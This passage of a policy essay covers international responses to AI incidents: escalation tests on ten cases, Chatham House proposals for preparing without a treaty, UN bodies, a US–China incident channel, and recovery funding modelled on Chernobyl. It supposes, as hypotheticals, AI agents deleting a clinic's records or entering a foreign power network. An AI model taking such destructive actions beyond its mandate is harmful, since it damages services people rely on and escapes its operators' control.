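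Gomez and colleagues tried the tests on ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The escalated cases included a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude against several countries, and sexualised images that users of xAI's Grok were producing at about 6,700 an hour. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Ten cases are too few to show how often the method would be wrong, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

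Some dangers would be invisible to any single company. Russian military intelligence funded a network of false news sites that no developer's monitoring detected. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered it. An international office would therefore need reports from governments as well as companies, and governments are reluctant to share intelligence.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes incident reports as evidence for refining and enforcing "red lines", agreed limits on what AI may do. If companies keep having near-misses of the same kind, for example, governments may have drawn a line in the wrong place.

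Gomez and colleagues deliberately left open which institution should do what. Their framework can therefore be used to determine that an incident needs an international response, but not who should receive the warning or who must respond to it.

### Preparing without a new treaty

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that countries will agree on binding rules before something goes badly wrong. The United States has little reason to restrain its own industry, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential models. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, their study for the British research institute Chatham House, they consider what governments could prepare now and use after a crisis.

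One option is for existing organisations to write emergency procedures within their present mandates, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to a financial shock caused by AI, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders.

Adopting such procedures is quick and cheap, but an organisation cannot use them to give itself powers that its members never granted. The UN office could call every affected government within an hour, but it could not make anyone disconnect a computer. The financial body would be better placed because its members include central banks and regulators with their own powers. The procedures would work best where national authorities can already act and mainly need to know what the others are doing.

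Governments could also draft a treaty before a crisis. A text on cutting the use of certain refrigerants was ready years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest drafting separate modules so that governments could pick the ones that fit the crisis. The draft would need an agreed scope and main obligations, room for later changes, and existing institutions to enforce it. It would be of little use if responding to the emergency required an answer to a question the negotiators had put off, such as who may inspect a model.

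Another proposal would give national AI institutes a formal role in crises and the money to carry it out. The institutes already know the models and the companies' engineers. But if they could recommend an emergency shutdown, they might lose some of the voluntary access that Britain's institute relies on. The institutes could follow the nuclear example by reporting the facts and leaving any shutdown order to another authority.

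Wilkinson and colleagues also compared earlier crises to see which had produced lasting institutions. They argue that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because of four conditions: all the major powers suffered, capable institutions already existed, people agreed on what had happened, and somebody had the authority to act. COVID-19 was large enough to force cooperation but lacked these conditions, and governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines.

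An AI emergency could easily resemble the pandemic more than the banking crisis. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government might suspect an attack and the US government might deny responsibility, at least until investigators had seen the developer's records. The July breach fell far short of the first condition, since its best-known victim and the developer were companies in the same country. Waiting for a crisis to create cooperation is therefore risky, as Wilkinson and colleagues recognise when they recommend preparing beforehand.

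The World Internet Conference report makes a more ambitious proposal for a single platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, built around the UN's digital office and other UN bodies. The platform would coordinate policy, set standards, oversee how countries apply them, share warnings and help respond to emergencies. The report's contributors, many of them from Chinese companies and institutes, hope that international conventions will gradually turn the platform's rules into obligations.

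The plan usefully matches the level of discussion to the danger. Technical experts would deal with routine risks, specialist organisations with risks in their own fields, and senior political leaders with threats to whole societies. Agreeing on these levels in advance could save time in an emergency. The plan borrows from organisations for climate science, aviation, nuclear safety and health. Those organisations have separate staff and mandates, but the plan puts similar work on one platform, which could end up judging its own approvals. It also has no separate institution for rebuilding.

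### What exists now

The United Nations has separated scientific assessment of AI from policy discussion. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write an annual assessment that must not prescribe policy. Governments discuss policy in a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel is close to the first of the four bodies that Ho and colleagues proposed, and it has the buffer they wanted between science and politics. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

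The network of AI institutes has compared testing methods and run joint tests of models, but it has no power over developers. In late 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and made measurement and evaluation its stated purpose, which moved it further from an emergency role.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, such as Beijing suspecting sabotage if an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese power company's network. Any warnings would probably be secret, so the public has little way to judge how well the channel works.

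A telephone line between governments does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff used it every week for small matters, because an emergency call would then not be a political event in itself.

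| Arrangement | What it can do | Main limit in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence every year | No duty to investigate a particular incident |
| UN dialogue | Bring governments together to discuss policy | Meets about once a year and gives no orders |
| Network of AI institutes | Test models and compare methods | No power over developers, and China is not a member |
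| US–China channel | Carry a warning between the two leading AI powers | Other affected countries have no part in it |

None of the four bodies would be responsible for responding to emergencies. A country outside the network whose hospitals suddenly failed would have to decide for itself whether to call the United Nations, the developer, a friendly government or a cybersecurity company.

### Recovery in a country without the means

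Costa Rica depended on voluntary help from abroad to recover from a cyberattack in 2022. In April a criminal gang called Conti encrypted the finance ministry's computers, and the tax and customs systems stayed down for weeks. The new president declared a national emergency in May. The United States, Spain and Microsoft were among those that helped, and in March 2023 the US government promised $25 million to strengthen the country's defences. If an AI system damaged 30 countries in the same week, the usual donors would be busy repairing their own networks.

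Two nuclear conventions, agreed within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, offer a partial model for responding to AI accidents. One requires a government to give early notice of an accident that could affect its neighbours, and the other sets out how a country can ask for help through the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI convention on assistance could list in advance which governments and companies would lend engineers, spare computers or clean copies of software. Countries might accept it more readily than inspections, because it would not require anyone to reveal a model.

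Rebuilding at Chernobyl needed another institution because Ukraine could not afford to make the ruined reactor safe alone. From 1997, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development managed a fund to which more than 40 countries contributed. A new steel cover, which cost about €1.5 billion, slid into place in November 2016, thirty years after the accident. The bank could hold the contributors' money for two decades and account for how it was spent, but it had no role in fighting the fire and no authority over nuclear safety.

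A similar division could work after an AI emergency. The affected government would lead, since it runs the hospitals and knows which services people need first. The UN Development Programme could start work quickly because it already has offices in most poorer countries, and a development bank could hold the money. Somebody would have to choose the bank beforehand to avoid the scattered payments that followed the Ebola epidemic.

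Deciding who should pay is harder. The national recovery funds in current proposals would collect money from a country's own developers, presumably to help victims at home. Unless the law said otherwise, an American fund would owe nothing to a clinic in Kenya whose records an American company's AI agents had deleted. The clinic could sue in the United States, but it would need lawyers, several years and evidence that only the company had. To cover such victims, a fund could accept claims directly from abroad, and developers could pay into it according to how widely their systems operate.
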